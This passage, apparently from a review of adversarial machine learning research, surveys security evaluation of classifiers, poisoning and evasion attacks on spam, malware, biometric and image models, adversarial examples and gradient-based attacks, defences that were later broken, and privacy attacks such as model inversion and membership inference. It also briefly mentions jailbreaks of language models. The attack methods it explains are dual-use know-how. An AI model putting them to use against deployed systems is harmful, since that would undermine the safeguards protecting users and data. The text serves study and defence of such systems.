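3. Find the best attack within those limits, by proof or by numerical optimisation.
4. Work out how much that attack can achieve.

They used this method to derive their bounds on poisoning a centroid detector. Such a bound covers every attacker who stays within the stated limits, including those who use techniques nobody has thought of. The Berkeley group claimed less for its own scheme, which Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) still describe as a framework for "qualitatively assessing" security.

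Kloft and Laskov followed Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They also assumed that the attacker knows the trained model at every moment, because anyone who can watch the traffic to a protected server can use that traffic to train nearly the same model. Their method works only if somebody can describe the learner and the attacker in equations simple enough to solve, which is feasible for a detector that averages points but much harder for most real products.

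### A model of the attacker

Designers usually have a collection of data and several candidate classifiers, but no theorem about any of them. For this situation, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, which a journal had first published in 2014, proposed simulating the attacker instead. Their model of the attacker has four parts:

| Part | What the designer specifies |
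|---|---|
| Goal | The violation (integrity, availability or privacy) and the specificity (from targeted to indiscriminate) |
| Knowledge | Whether the attacker knows the training data, the features, the type of algorithm and its trained parameters, and whether the attacker gets feedback from the classifier |
| Capability | Whether the attack is causative or exploratory, whether it changes the proportion of malicious samples, how many samples of each class the attacker controls, and which features the attacker can alter and by how much |
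| Strategy | The changes to the data that best achieve the goal, given the knowledge and capability |

The goal and the causative–exploratory distinction come from the Berkeley axes. The model adds an explicit list of what the attacker knows and numerical limits on what the attacker can change. It treats the attacker as rational, so once a designer has filled in the first three rows, the strategy is the solution to an optimisation problem. A spammer might want to maximise the share of spam that gets through, while someone trying to steal a fingerprint template from a biometric system might want to use as few queries as possible.

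### Reactive and proactive arms races

Biggio and colleagues wanted designers to test a classifier against simulated attacks before releasing it. In what they called the reactive arms race, the attacker studies the defences and gets round them, and the designer then analyses the new attack and retrains the classifier or adds features that detect it. Spammers and filter makers responded to each other in this way over image spam. In the proactive arms race, the designer models a plausible attacker, simulates the attack, measures the damage and redesigns the classifier if the damage is serious.

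Biggio and colleagues expected this to slow the reactive race but not end it, since attackers would need more time and skill to find a weakness.

A security evaluation is meant to find the attacks that a designer should counter before the classifier goes into use. Tests for concept drift can't replace it, because they measure how well a classifier recovers after the data have changed.

### Simulating an attack

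The evaluation starts with the ordinary split into training and test data. The designer then decides how the attack changes each set, using this formula for the samples x of a class y:

p(x | y) = p(x | y, altered) × P(altered | y) + p(x | y, unaltered) × P(unaltered | y)

A program builds the new set one sample at a time. It picks a class, decides at random whether the attacker has altered this sample, then draws the sample. Unaltered samples come from the original data, and altered ones come from a pool of simulated attacks. Suppose a test set should contain 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and the attacker disguises 40% of the spam. The program will produce about 5,000 legitimate emails, 3,000 ordinary spam messages and 2,000 disguised ones.

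The designer alters only the test set to simulate an evasion attack, and only the training set to simulate a poisoning attack like the one on an intrusion detector described below, though a causative attacker may tamper with both. In some poisoning attacks, such as the one on the centroid detector, the best position for each planted sample depends on the samples already planted, so the program has to generate them in order. The designer then trains the classifier on one set, tests it on the other, and repeats the process with stronger attacks.

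### Security evaluation curves

A security evaluation curve plots a classifier's performance against the strength of the attack. Strength can be, for example, the number of words a spammer changes or the share of training data an attacker plants. The curve starts at zero strength, where performance is the result of the ordinary accuracy test.

In an invented example, two filters each score the same 100 spam messages. Filter A relies on a few strongly weighted words, so each good word that a spammer adds lowers a message's score by 2. Filter B spreads its weights, so each good word lowers the score by only 0.4. Filter A blocks 98 of the messages, 50 by a margin of 1 and 48 by a margin of 3. Filter B blocks 95, 45 by a margin of 1 and 50 by a margin of 3.

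| Good words added | Blocked by filter A | Blocked by filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 95 |
| 1 | 48 | 95 |
| 2 | 0 | 95 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

A designer who looks only at the top row will choose filter A, which is the worse choice if spammers add even one word. Lowd and Meek found a real case of this in 2005, when their more accurate maximum entropy filter was easier to evade by querying.

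Biggio and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 20,000 emails from a public collection, training on the first 10,000 and testing on the rest. They compared eight filters, combining two kinds of linear classifier (a support vector machine and logistic regression) with four vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. The simulated spammer knew every weight and could insert or disguise a limited number of words in each message. Every change counted equally toward that limit, so the best attack was again to change the words with the largest weights first.

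The eight filters performed about equally well without an attack, but logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every attack strength. All eight failed completely once the spammer could change somewhere between 30 and 50 words, so even the best filter was not secure.

### Fingerprints, faces and network packets

Biggio and colleagues found that an impostor can fool a system that checks both a fingerprint and a face by faking only one of them. Security engineers had commonly believed that such a system was harder to fool than one that checks either trait alone, because an impostor would have to fake both. The researchers tested this on scores from 517 people. Their system multiplied two likelihood ratios, one for each trait, and accepted the person if the product was high enough. They set the threshold to accept 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. The system then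 accepted 10% of impostors who had a perfect copy of the victim's face, and about 70% of those who had a perfect copy of the fingerprint.

One fake can be enough because the system multiplies the evidence from the fingerprint and the face. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it requires a product of 100. If a copied fingerprint is 10,000 times as likely to come from the real user as from an impostor, and the face is 20 times as likely to be an impostor's, the product is 10,000 divided by 20, or 500, and the system accepts the impostor. The 70% figure is probably too high for fakes made in practice, because the simulation gave each impostor the victim's own matching score. Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that assuming perfect fakes might be too pessimistic.

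Their third case was poisoning. An intrusion detector learned what normal traffic looks like from 20,000 web packets. Like PAYL, it used the frequency of each byte value. The designer had to choose a setting, γ, that controls how closely the detector fits individual training packets. The attacker planted packets with the same byte frequencies as later intrusions.

Without an attack, the detector performed slightly better with γ = 0.5 than with γ = 0.01. But once planted packets made up about 1% of the training data, it performed worse with γ = 0.5, while with γ = 0.01 it hardly deteriorated until planted packets exceeded 30%. A high γ makes the detector accept a small region around every training packet, including the planted ones, and the later intrusions fall within those regions.

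None of these simulations built a working attack. The spam test altered lists of words, the biometric test replaced scores, and the intrusion test copied byte frequencies. Biggio and colleagues explained that an attacker could produce the harmless planted packets by shuffling the bytes of a real intrusion, which leaves the frequencies unchanged. Shuffling would generally not work against the version of PAYL that counts pairs of adjacent bytes.

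### Degrees of knowledge

The spammer in these tests knew everything about the filter, whereas the impostor knew only whom to imitate and which traits the system checked. In "Wild Patterns", Biggio and Roli later defined three levels according to whether the attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters:

- **Perfect knowledge** means knowing all four.
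- **Limited knowledge** typically means knowing the features and the kind of algorithm, but not the training data or parameters. The attacker collects similar data, trains a substitute model and attacks that, relying on transferability, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another. In a harder version, the attacker has to guess the algorithm too.
- **Zero knowledge** means knowing none of the four exactly, though the attacker can query the system.

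Even at the lowest level, the attacker has to know roughly which features matter. For example, adding code that never runs won't help evade a malware detector that only observes what a program does.

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, objected that researchers used such labels inconsistently. One "black-box" attacker in the literature knew all the features, while another had only the raw data. Real systems also mix secrecy and openness. A commercial malware detector might use a published algorithm, private training data, and a combination of known and secret features. Their FAIL model therefore describes an attacker along four separate dimensions:

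- **Features:** which features does the attacker know, and can the attacker see their exact values?
- **Algorithm:** does the attacker know the kind of algorithm, how it was trained and its parameters?
- **Instances:** how much of the training data does the attacker have, and is it enough to train a good substitute?
- **Leverage:** which features can the attacker change, and with what side effects?

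The scheme Šrndić and Laskov had used to attack PDFrate covered features, training data and the classifier, but not leverage. Suciu and colleagues also checked published attacks against FAIL to find dimensions on which researchers had made assumptions without stating or testing them.

Suciu and colleagues' experiments showed that some dimensions matter more than others. They tried a poisoning attack called StingRay on the Android malware detector DREBIN. The attacker adds a few features of a particular malicious app to harmless apps that resemble it. The altered apps still look harmless, but training on them leads the detector to accept the malicious app. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded half the time. One who knew only 20% or 60% of the features succeeded at most 12% of the time, although the attack often appeared to work on the attacker's substitute model. They concluded that keeping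 features secret might be a useful defence.

Reducing an attacker's leverage did not always make the attack less successful. On an image classifier, StingRay succeeded more often when the attacker could alter only part of each picture. Suciu and colleagues attributed this to the smaller changes, which made the planted images less conspicuous. But an attacker who can alter the whole picture can also leave part of it unchanged, so the attacker with more leverage was not using the best attack available. Tests with perfect knowledge, which Biggio and Roli describe as giving an upper limit on the damage, do so only if the simulated attack is the best one.

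### Attacks nobody thought of

A simulation can test only the attacks its designer has thought of. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that adversaries would move to whatever an evaluation left out, and Kloft and Laskov went further, writing that security properties "cannot be established experimentally". Security depends on what could happen, which cannot be determined from the average results that experiments measure.

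A defence that stops one attack can fail against another. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tested a PDF malware detector with the most aggressive evasion they could devise, and only 0.025% of malicious files got past its nonlinear classifier. They suggested that nonlinear classifiers might be inherently robust. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack was suited to linear classifiers, and an attack that followed the nonlinear classifier's gradient later defeated such detectors. Similarly, the RONI defence caught every dictionary email in the SpamBayes tests, but it detected none of the planted apps when Suciu and colleagues tried it against the StingRay attack on DREBIN, because each app does little harm on its own.

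Biggio and colleagues accepted that their results depend on the data and the simulated attack, but argued that a full mathematical model of the problem and the adversary may be very difficult to build for a real application. Mathematical analysis has a similar limitation. Kloft and Laskov acknowledged that useful results have to concern specific attacks on specific algorithms. For example, a bound for an attacker who controls 10% of the traffic doesn't apply to one who controls 60%.

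The objection is also weaker when the designer simulates the best possible attack instead of a known trick. In the spam test, no choice of 20 word changes could have lowered a message's score more than the simulated one, so the result holds for every spammer limited to 20 changes, however they pick the words. This guarantee requires a linear filter, because a gradient search against a nonlinear classifier may miss the best attack. It also covers only changes to words, so a designer in 2004 could not have learned from it that spammers would soon put the whole message in an image.

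## Adversarial examples in deep networks, 2013–2018

An attacker can find the best attack on a linear spam filter without searching, because each word has the same weight in every email. In a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so an attacker has to recalculate that effect after every change. In 2013, two groups of researchers used gradients to do this, one to evade malware detectors and the other to understand what image classifiers had learned. The work on images became far better known, and researchers began to describe attacks by how much they changed a picture.

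A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and a deep network has many layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed function to the result. During training, an algorithm repeatedly calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker can use almost the same calculation to adjust the input while keeping the weights fixed.

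### Gradient descent as an evasion attack

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which had first appeared in 2013, described evasion as an optimisation problem:

minimise over x: g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

Here x₀ is the original malicious input, g is the classifier's score (positive for malicious inputs), and d_max is the largest change the attacker can make. The attack takes small steps in the direction that lowers g fastest. If a step exceeds d_max, the attack moves the input back to the edge of the permitted region. It continues after the classifier's decision has changed, because a defender could catch an input just across the boundary by adjusting the threshold slightly.

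Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on detectors that count keywords in PDF files. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to evade a linear SVM. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade only because the attack's search was failing. Far from the decision boundary, a network's output can be almost flat, so the gradient is close to zero and the search stops. The attack evaded the networks far more often after the researchers added a term to its objective that pulled the input towards known harmless files.

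An attacker without a copy of the detector could train a substitute on 100 files, labelled by querying the detector, and succeed almost as often as one who had it. The paper also shows a handwritten 3 that the attack altered until an SVM classified it as a 7. The limit on the total change represented the attacker's effort and allowed visible changes.

### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a network f give a picture x a chosen wrong label l:

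minimise ‖r‖, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel in its permitted range

According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers were trying to visualise what networks had learned, and expected the background or the object's shape to change. Instead, the altered pictures looked the same as the originals. One network classified a slightly altered picture of a vehicle as an ostrich. Such inputs became known as adversarial examples.

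Some adversarial examples also fooled networks other than the one they were made for. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST digits. Examples made for a network trained on one half caused error rates of only 5.1% to 8.2% in networks trained on the other half. When the researchers enlarged the changes to the images, the rates rose to between 22% and 50%.

### How tiny changes add up

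In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks were vulnerable because of their linearity. Many researchers had suspected that the cause was the networks' high nonlinearity. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes the 2014 explanation as a sharp contrast with the view then developing.

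They began with a linear classifier. Suppose an attacker may change every input by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to change each one by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, the score shifts by:

ε × m × n

In an example with invented weights, a classifier recognises a panda when the score is above 0, and a picture scores 5. If each input changes by ε = 0.007 and the weights have an average size of m = 0.05, each change lowers the score by 0.00035 on average. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so its score falls by only 0.27. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the same change to each input lowers its score by about 53, to −48.

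Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equal in size, choosing the sign of each change at random typically shifts the score of the larger picture by about 0.14. This is why a classifier can be accurate on noisy photographs and still fail on adversarial examples. The calculation assumes that weights stay the same size as the number of inputs grows. If they shrink, the total shift grows more slowly.

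Deep networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. They therefore treated the network as linear around a given input, which gave them the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the cost used in training, θ the network's weights, x the picture and y its correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how the cost changes with each pixel, and the sign function keeps only whether the cost rises or falls. The method needs one gradient calculation per picture, whereas the search by Szegedy and colleagues needed many steps. In the paper's best-known example, a network classified a picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a change with ε = 0.007, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

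With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method raised a neural network's error rate to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits. A combination of twelve networks did no better, with an error rate of 91.1%, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples depend on the quirks of individual networks.

The linear explanation also predicts that models trained on the same task will make similar mistakes, because they learn similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and a deliberately nonlinear model. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

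### Perturbation norms

An attacker can also change a few pixels a lot. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) calculated how each pixel affects the score of every class. Their attack repeatedly picks a pair of pixels that together raise the score of the attacker's chosen class and lower the others, then sets both to full brightness. It uses pairs because one pixel can compensate when the other narrowly fails one of these conditions. For example, brightening one pixel might raise the chosen class at a rate of 5 but raise the others by 0.1, while brightening a second lowers the chosen class by 0.5 and the others by 6. Together they raise the chosen class by 4.5 and lower the others by 5.9.

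Out of 270,000 attempts on MNIST digits, 97.1% produced the chosen wrong answer. Successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784.

A norm is a formula that expresses the size of a set of changes as one number, and these studies used four norms. The third column gives the value of each norm when three pixels change by 0.3, 0 and −0.4.

| Norm | What it measures | Size | An attack that limits or minimises it |
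|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of pixels changed | 2 | Papernot and colleagues |
| L1 | Sum of the changes | 0.7 | Biggio and colleagues |
| L2 | Straight-line distance | 0.5 | Szegedy and colleagues |
| L∞ | Largest single change | 0.4 | Goodfellow and colleagues |

The best attack on a given classifier depends on the norm used to limit the change. If the norm limits the total change to a linear classifier's input, the best attack changes only the feature with the largest weight, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer changed only the feature with the best return. If the norm limits the change to each feature separately, the best attack changes all of them. A robustness figure for an image classifier therefore means little without the norm and the size of ε.

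A small norm was supposed to guarantee that a person would still see the original object. Papernot and colleagues tested this with 349 online participants. When no more than 14.29% of the pixels had changed, participants identified about 90% of the digits correctly, compared with 95.3% for unaltered digits. But the researchers asked only whether each picture showed a digit and which one, so they did not test whether participants noticed the changes.

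### A grid of goals and capabilities

The same paper contains a taxonomy of attacks on deep networks in the form of a grid. One axis lists four goals in order of difficulty:

| Goal | What the attacker achieves |
|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | The network becomes less sure of its answer |
| Misclassification | The network gives any wrong answer |
| Targeted misclassification | Some input, perhaps one that looks like noise, gets a chosen label |
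| Source/target misclassification | A particular input, such as an existing picture of a 3, gets a chosen label |

The other axis lists five kinds of attacker, from strongest to weakest. The strongest knows the training data and the complete network, including its weights. The second knows the network but not the data. The third has only data from the same source as the training data. The fourth can use the network as an oracle, sending it inputs and observing its outputs. The weakest has some inputs and their outputs but can't choose the inputs. Papernot and colleagues classified their own attack under the hardest goal and the second-strongest attacker.

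The grid separates kinds of knowledge that the Berkeley taxonomy had left out, but it covers far fewer kinds of attack. All four goals violate integrity, and all five attackers act after training. It also has no axis for the size of the change to the input. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), a later survey, contains a similar grid for poisoning.

### How "targeted" changed its meaning

In the Berkeley taxonomy, a targeted attack focuses on particular inputs. In work on deep networks, the term came to mean an attack meant to produce a particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. The older taxonomy didn't need this distinction because a spam filter has only two classes, so spam can be misclassified in only one way, whereas each digit in MNIST, which has ten classes, can be misclassified in nine.

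Biggio and Roli kept the older meaning and added a separate property, error specificity, which describes whether the attacker wants a specific wrong answer. For example, an attacker who wants every stop sign read as a speed-limit sign is indiscriminate about inputs but specific about the error.

The newer meaning of "targeted" spread beyond images. Alhajjar and colleagues used it in 2020 for intrusion detectors, although their models had only two classes, benign and malicious. They contrasted targeted attacks with "reliability attacks", which are meant to maximise errors of any kind. Two papers on targeted attacks may therefore use different definitions of the term.

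### Transfer and query access

An attacker with white-box access can calculate the gradient directly, while one without it can use a substitute model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and other researchers built a substitute without any of the target's training data. They generated artificial inputs, collected the target's outputs, and trained the substitute on both. A network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with the substitute. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%.

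The researchers had created these models on their own accounts, so they were not attacking anyone else's product. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that the earlier experiment used a Google service that customers train on their own data. It instead attacked Google Cloud Vision, which Google had already trained on its own large data set.

An attacker can also estimate the gradient without a substitute, by querying the target with slightly changed inputs and observing how its confidence scores change. This takes more queries but doesn't depend on transfer. A service that returns only labels gives such an attacker less information per query than one that returns scores. Limiting the number of queries hinders both methods, though an attacker who trains a substitute can stop querying once the substitute is good enough.

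### Discovery or rediscovery?

Biggio and Roli argued that deep learning researchers had independently rediscovered much that others already knew. Spammers, and researchers simulating them, had evaded linear classifiers since 2004. The 2013 attack on PDF detectors had used gradients, kept changes within a distance limit and trained a substitute for a model the attacker could not see, all of which Biggio and Roli said others later rediscovered. The paper by Goodfellow and colleagues supports their complaint, since its reference list includes no work on evading spam filters or malware detectors. Papernot and colleagues, however, did cite the 2013 attack and the Berkeley taxonomy.

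The 2013 digit example attacked a linear SVM, although Biggio and Roli described it as the first against a nonlinear learning algorithm on MNIST. The nonlinear classifiers in the 2013 paper were PDF detectors. This overstatement doesn't affect Biggio and Roli's broader claim about gradient attacks.

The image research still added a good deal to the earlier work. The altered pictures looked the same as the originals, whereas emails that fooled spam filters visibly contained extra words. Biggio and Roli described their own test of transfer as one where the attacker trained the same algorithm on different data, while Szegedy and colleagues also found transfer between networks with different structures. The targeted models were also much larger, and many had nothing to do with security. These networks had learned their features from the pixels and were among the most accurate available, so their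 weakness was harder to blame on crude features than a malware detector's.

### Does a small perturbation describe an attacker?

Goodfellow and colleagues, who helped popularise small perturbations, based the size limit on the precision of digital images rather than on an attacker's needs. They argued that a sensible classifier should ignore differences too small for a camera to record. Biggio and Roli accepted minimal changes as a way to study a network's sensitivity, but thought a real attacker would use the whole permitted change to make the network as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

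In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) objected more generally that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract games unrelated to any particular security problem. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Someone uploading a pirated film needs viewers to enjoy it, but doesn't need it to look identical to the original. Many attackers don't start from a given picture and can try different inputs until one works. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real case in which the attacker needed the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original to people.

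"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) proposed classifying attackers by the inputs they can use. The most constrained attacker must make an indistinguishable change to a fixed input, while the least constrained can use any input. Between them are attackers who must preserve an input's content and attackers who can choose any input that will not arouse suspicion. Pierazzi and colleagues set similar conditions for modified software, such as preserved semantics and plausibility.

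One reply was that research on small perturbations has purposes besides stopping attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) names two, testing an algorithm's worst-case behaviour and measuring progress towards human abilities. Such tiny changes do not fool people, so a network that they fool must process pictures differently. Testing with small changes can also expose a weak defence, since an attacker who can make larger changes can make small ones too. But a defence that withstands small changes may still fail against a rotated picture or a sticker, so passing this test alone shows little about security. Gilmer and colleagues' criticism is therefore strongest against papers that present such a result as protection for a deployed system.

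### Defences and adaptive evaluation

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed adversarial training, in which a network trains on adversarial examples that are regenerated as its weights change. On MNIST, this reduced the error rate under the fast gradient sign method from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. The network's remaining wrong answers still had an average confidence of 81.4%. The test also used the same one-step attack as the training, so it did not measure how the network would fare against an attacker who took several smaller steps.

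An adaptive evaluation tests a defence against an attacker who knows about it and designs an attack to defeat it. This matters because a defence can make adversarial examples harder to find without correcting the network's errors. Distillation, for example, seemed to protect networks by making their gradients much less useful to an attacker. According to Biggio and Roli, attacks on a substitute with a smoother decision function defeated it, because the adversarial examples transferred to the defended network. In the 2013 PDF experiments, flat regions had accidentally made neural networks look secure in the same way.

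Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year and found that seven relied on hiding or distorting gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the limits that the defences' own designers had set. If a defence processed the picture with an operation that had no useful gradient, they used the gradient of a smooth approximation instead. If it made random changes, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

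One defence that withstood their attacks was a form of adversarial training by Madry and colleagues, which used a multi-step attack to generate training examples. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it still classified about 47% of pictures correctly when an attacker could change every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

Progress since then has been slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Laws and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reported about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same limit, against a tougher standard set of attacks. Accuracy on unaltered images is close to 100%. They projected that accuracy under attack would level off at around 90%, roughly where human accuracy also levelled off, because some attacked images no longer look like their original class. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder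 to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still counted small perturbations among the simple problems that had seen slow progress in a decade of research. They expected attacks on language models, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse), to be harder to define and measure.

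## Model inversion, membership inference and model extraction

An attacker who trains a substitute on a model's outputs takes information from the model, but only as a step towards causing it to make mistakes. From 2013 onwards, researchers studied attackers whose goal is the information itself.

### Property inference

*Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, 2013) begins with a commercial problem between two firms that sell speech recognisers using the same public algorithm. One firm's product may work better because of its training data, and the other firm would like to know what that data contained. Ateniese and colleagues wrote that they were not interested in privacy leaks, since recordings of common words contain no personal secrets.

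The attacker has a complete copy of the trained classifier, knows which algorithm produced it, and wants to know whether the training set had a certain property, such as containing only speakers with an Indian accent. The attacker assembles many data sets, some with the property and some without, and trains a classifier on each. A "meta-classifier" learns to tell the two groups of classifiers apart by their parameters, and the attacker applies it to the target.

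For the speech recogniser, the meta-classifier judged the numbers for one phoneme (a unit of sound) at a time. It classified about 91% of 1,016 test records correctly, and about 97% when the researchers kept only the five phonemes that best separated the accents. The second test was to judge whether all or none of the web traffic in a network traffic classifier's training set had gone to Google's search engine, and 96% of the judgements were correct.

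Both tests used extreme cases. Detecting that 30% of the speakers had a certain accent, for example, would be harder than detecting that all of them did. Ateniese and colleagues conceded that nobody was likely to sell a classifier trained on such biased data, but they could not get legal permission to attack a commercial product.

### Model inversion

Fredrikson and colleagues published two attacks called "model inversion" that produce different outputs. The first, from 2014, targeted a model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The attacker uses the model, part of the patient's medical record and the patient's actual dose to try to infer the patient's genetic markers.

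The attacker can run the model with each possible marker and see which prediction best fits the dose the patient actually takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model recommends 6 mg a day for a patient of this age and weight with variant A, 4 mg with variant B and 2 mg with variant C. If the patient takes 2.2 mg, the best guess is C, unless C is so rare that B is more likely.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) argued that inferring a patient's genetic information from their dose is not necessarily a privacy breach by the model. The link between gene and dose is a scientific fact about the whole population, and anyone who knows it can make the same inference about any patient. They reported that the attack was only 4% more accurate for patients whose records the model had trained on. In *Towards the Science of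 Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) also thought it unclear whether the genetic information came from the model or from its strong correlation with the dose, which the attacker already knew.

The patient's genotype is exposed whether or not their record was in the training set, so patients would gain almost nothing by keeping their records out. The objection is therefore about who could have prevented the exposure. The developer cannot remove the link between genotype and dose without ruining the model, but a hospital can restrict who sees the dose.

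The second attack, in 2015, targeted a face-recognition model with one class per person. The attacker picks a person, i, and searches for the image x that maximises f_i(x), the model's confidence that x shows that person. This resembles a gradient-based evasion attack, except that x doesn't have to stay close to an original picture. It works best when the attacker has the model's parameters. With query access alone, it needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one recognisable face, according to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016).

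Shokri and colleagues described the resulting image as an average of the features that characterise a class, rather than a training photograph. They said it was recognisable only because every photograph in the class showed the same person. When they ran the attack on a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes contain many different aeroplanes or dogs, the images showed no recognisable object.

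### Membership inference

Shokri and colleagues instead studied an attacker who already has a full record and wants to know whether it was used to train the model. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

The attack exploits the fact that models often behave differently on inputs they have trained on, for example by being more confident. Its main cause is overfitting, which means that a model does better on its training data than on new data from the same source. The attacker needs only query access, and learns to recognise the difference by practising on "shadow models":

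1. Collect or generate data that resembles the target's training data.
2. Train several shadow models on parts of it, using the same algorithm or the same commercial service as the target.
3. Query each shadow model with records it trained on and records it did not, and label the outputs "in" or "out".
4. Train an attack model for each class to tell the two kinds of output apart, then give it the target's output for the record in question.

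An attacker with no suitable data can generate some by querying the target model. Starting from a random record, the attacker changes a few features at a time and keeps any change that raises the target's confidence. In one experiment, this took an average of 156 queries per record.

Most of the tests used equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right half the time. These are results for models that Google's service trained, where precision is the share of records judged to be members that really were:

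| Task | Classes | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on test data | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census data | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Shopping style | 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Shopping style | 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| Shopping style | 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Hospital procedure | 100 | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

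The attack failed on the census and digit models, which had few classes and small gaps between training and test accuracy. On the shopping task with 100 classes, the attack's median results were 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's in its default setting. These figures appear as accuracy in the paper's introduction but as precision in its detailed results.

Precision depends on what share of the candidates are members. If half are members, an attack that catches every member with 94% precision wrongly flags about 6 in 100 non-members. If only one candidate in 100 is a member, the same attack flags about six non-members for every member. An attacker checking a long list with so few members would be wrong about most of the people flagged, even with the strongest result.

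Shokri and colleagues concluded that leakage depends on a model's type and structure as well as on overfitting. In a second setting, Amazon's model had a larger gap between training and test accuracy than Google's but leaked less; the attack reached a median precision of 84% against it.

They tested defences on their own shopping model, where the attack was 92% accurate. Returning only the predicted label, without probabilities, reduced the attack's accuracy to 66%. A penalty on large weights reduced it to 77% and also raised the model's accuracy on new data from 66% to 72%. With a penalty ten times as strong, the attack was barely better than guessing, but the model's accuracy fell to 63%.

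Later attacks needed less preparation. *ML-Leaks* (2018) used one shadow model instead of many and did not require knowledge of the target model's structure. An even simpler attack treats a record as part of the training data if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) credits Yeom and colleagues with showing that this attack is nearly as accurate as a neural network trained on shadow models.

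### Measuring the link with overfitting

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, defined the attack as a game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population, and the attacker has to say which it is. The attacker's membership advantage is:

advantage = 2 × P(correct) − 1 = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

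Suppose an attacker labels 80 of 100 members and 30 of 100 outsiders as members. The attacker is right about 80 members and 70 outsiders, or 75% of the time. The advantage is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, which is also 0.8 − 0.3. Guessing gives an advantage of 0, and a perfect attack gives 1.

Under this definition, the attacker's advantage is directly linked to overfitting. If an attacker guesses "member" whenever the model classifies a record correctly, the true-positive rate is the model's accuracy on its training data, and the false-positive rate is its accuracy on new data. For Google's shopping model with 100 classes, the advantage is 0.999 − 0.659 = 0.34, so this attacker is right 67% of the time with one query per record.

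Yeom and colleagues showed that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary. A malicious training algorithm can produce a model that hardly overfits, yet someone who knows how to query it can learn exactly which records it was trained on. In the Berkeley taxonomy, using such an algorithm would be a causative attack on privacy, whereas Shokri and colleagues' attack is exploratory.

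They also compared membership inference with attribute inference, in which the attacker fills in a missing part of a record, as in the warfarin attack. They measured an attack's success only by how much better it does on training records than on the general population. By this measure, most of the warfarin attack's success disappears, because it worked nearly as well on other patients. They proved that an advantage in attribute inference implies one in membership inference, but did not prove the converse.

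### Model extraction

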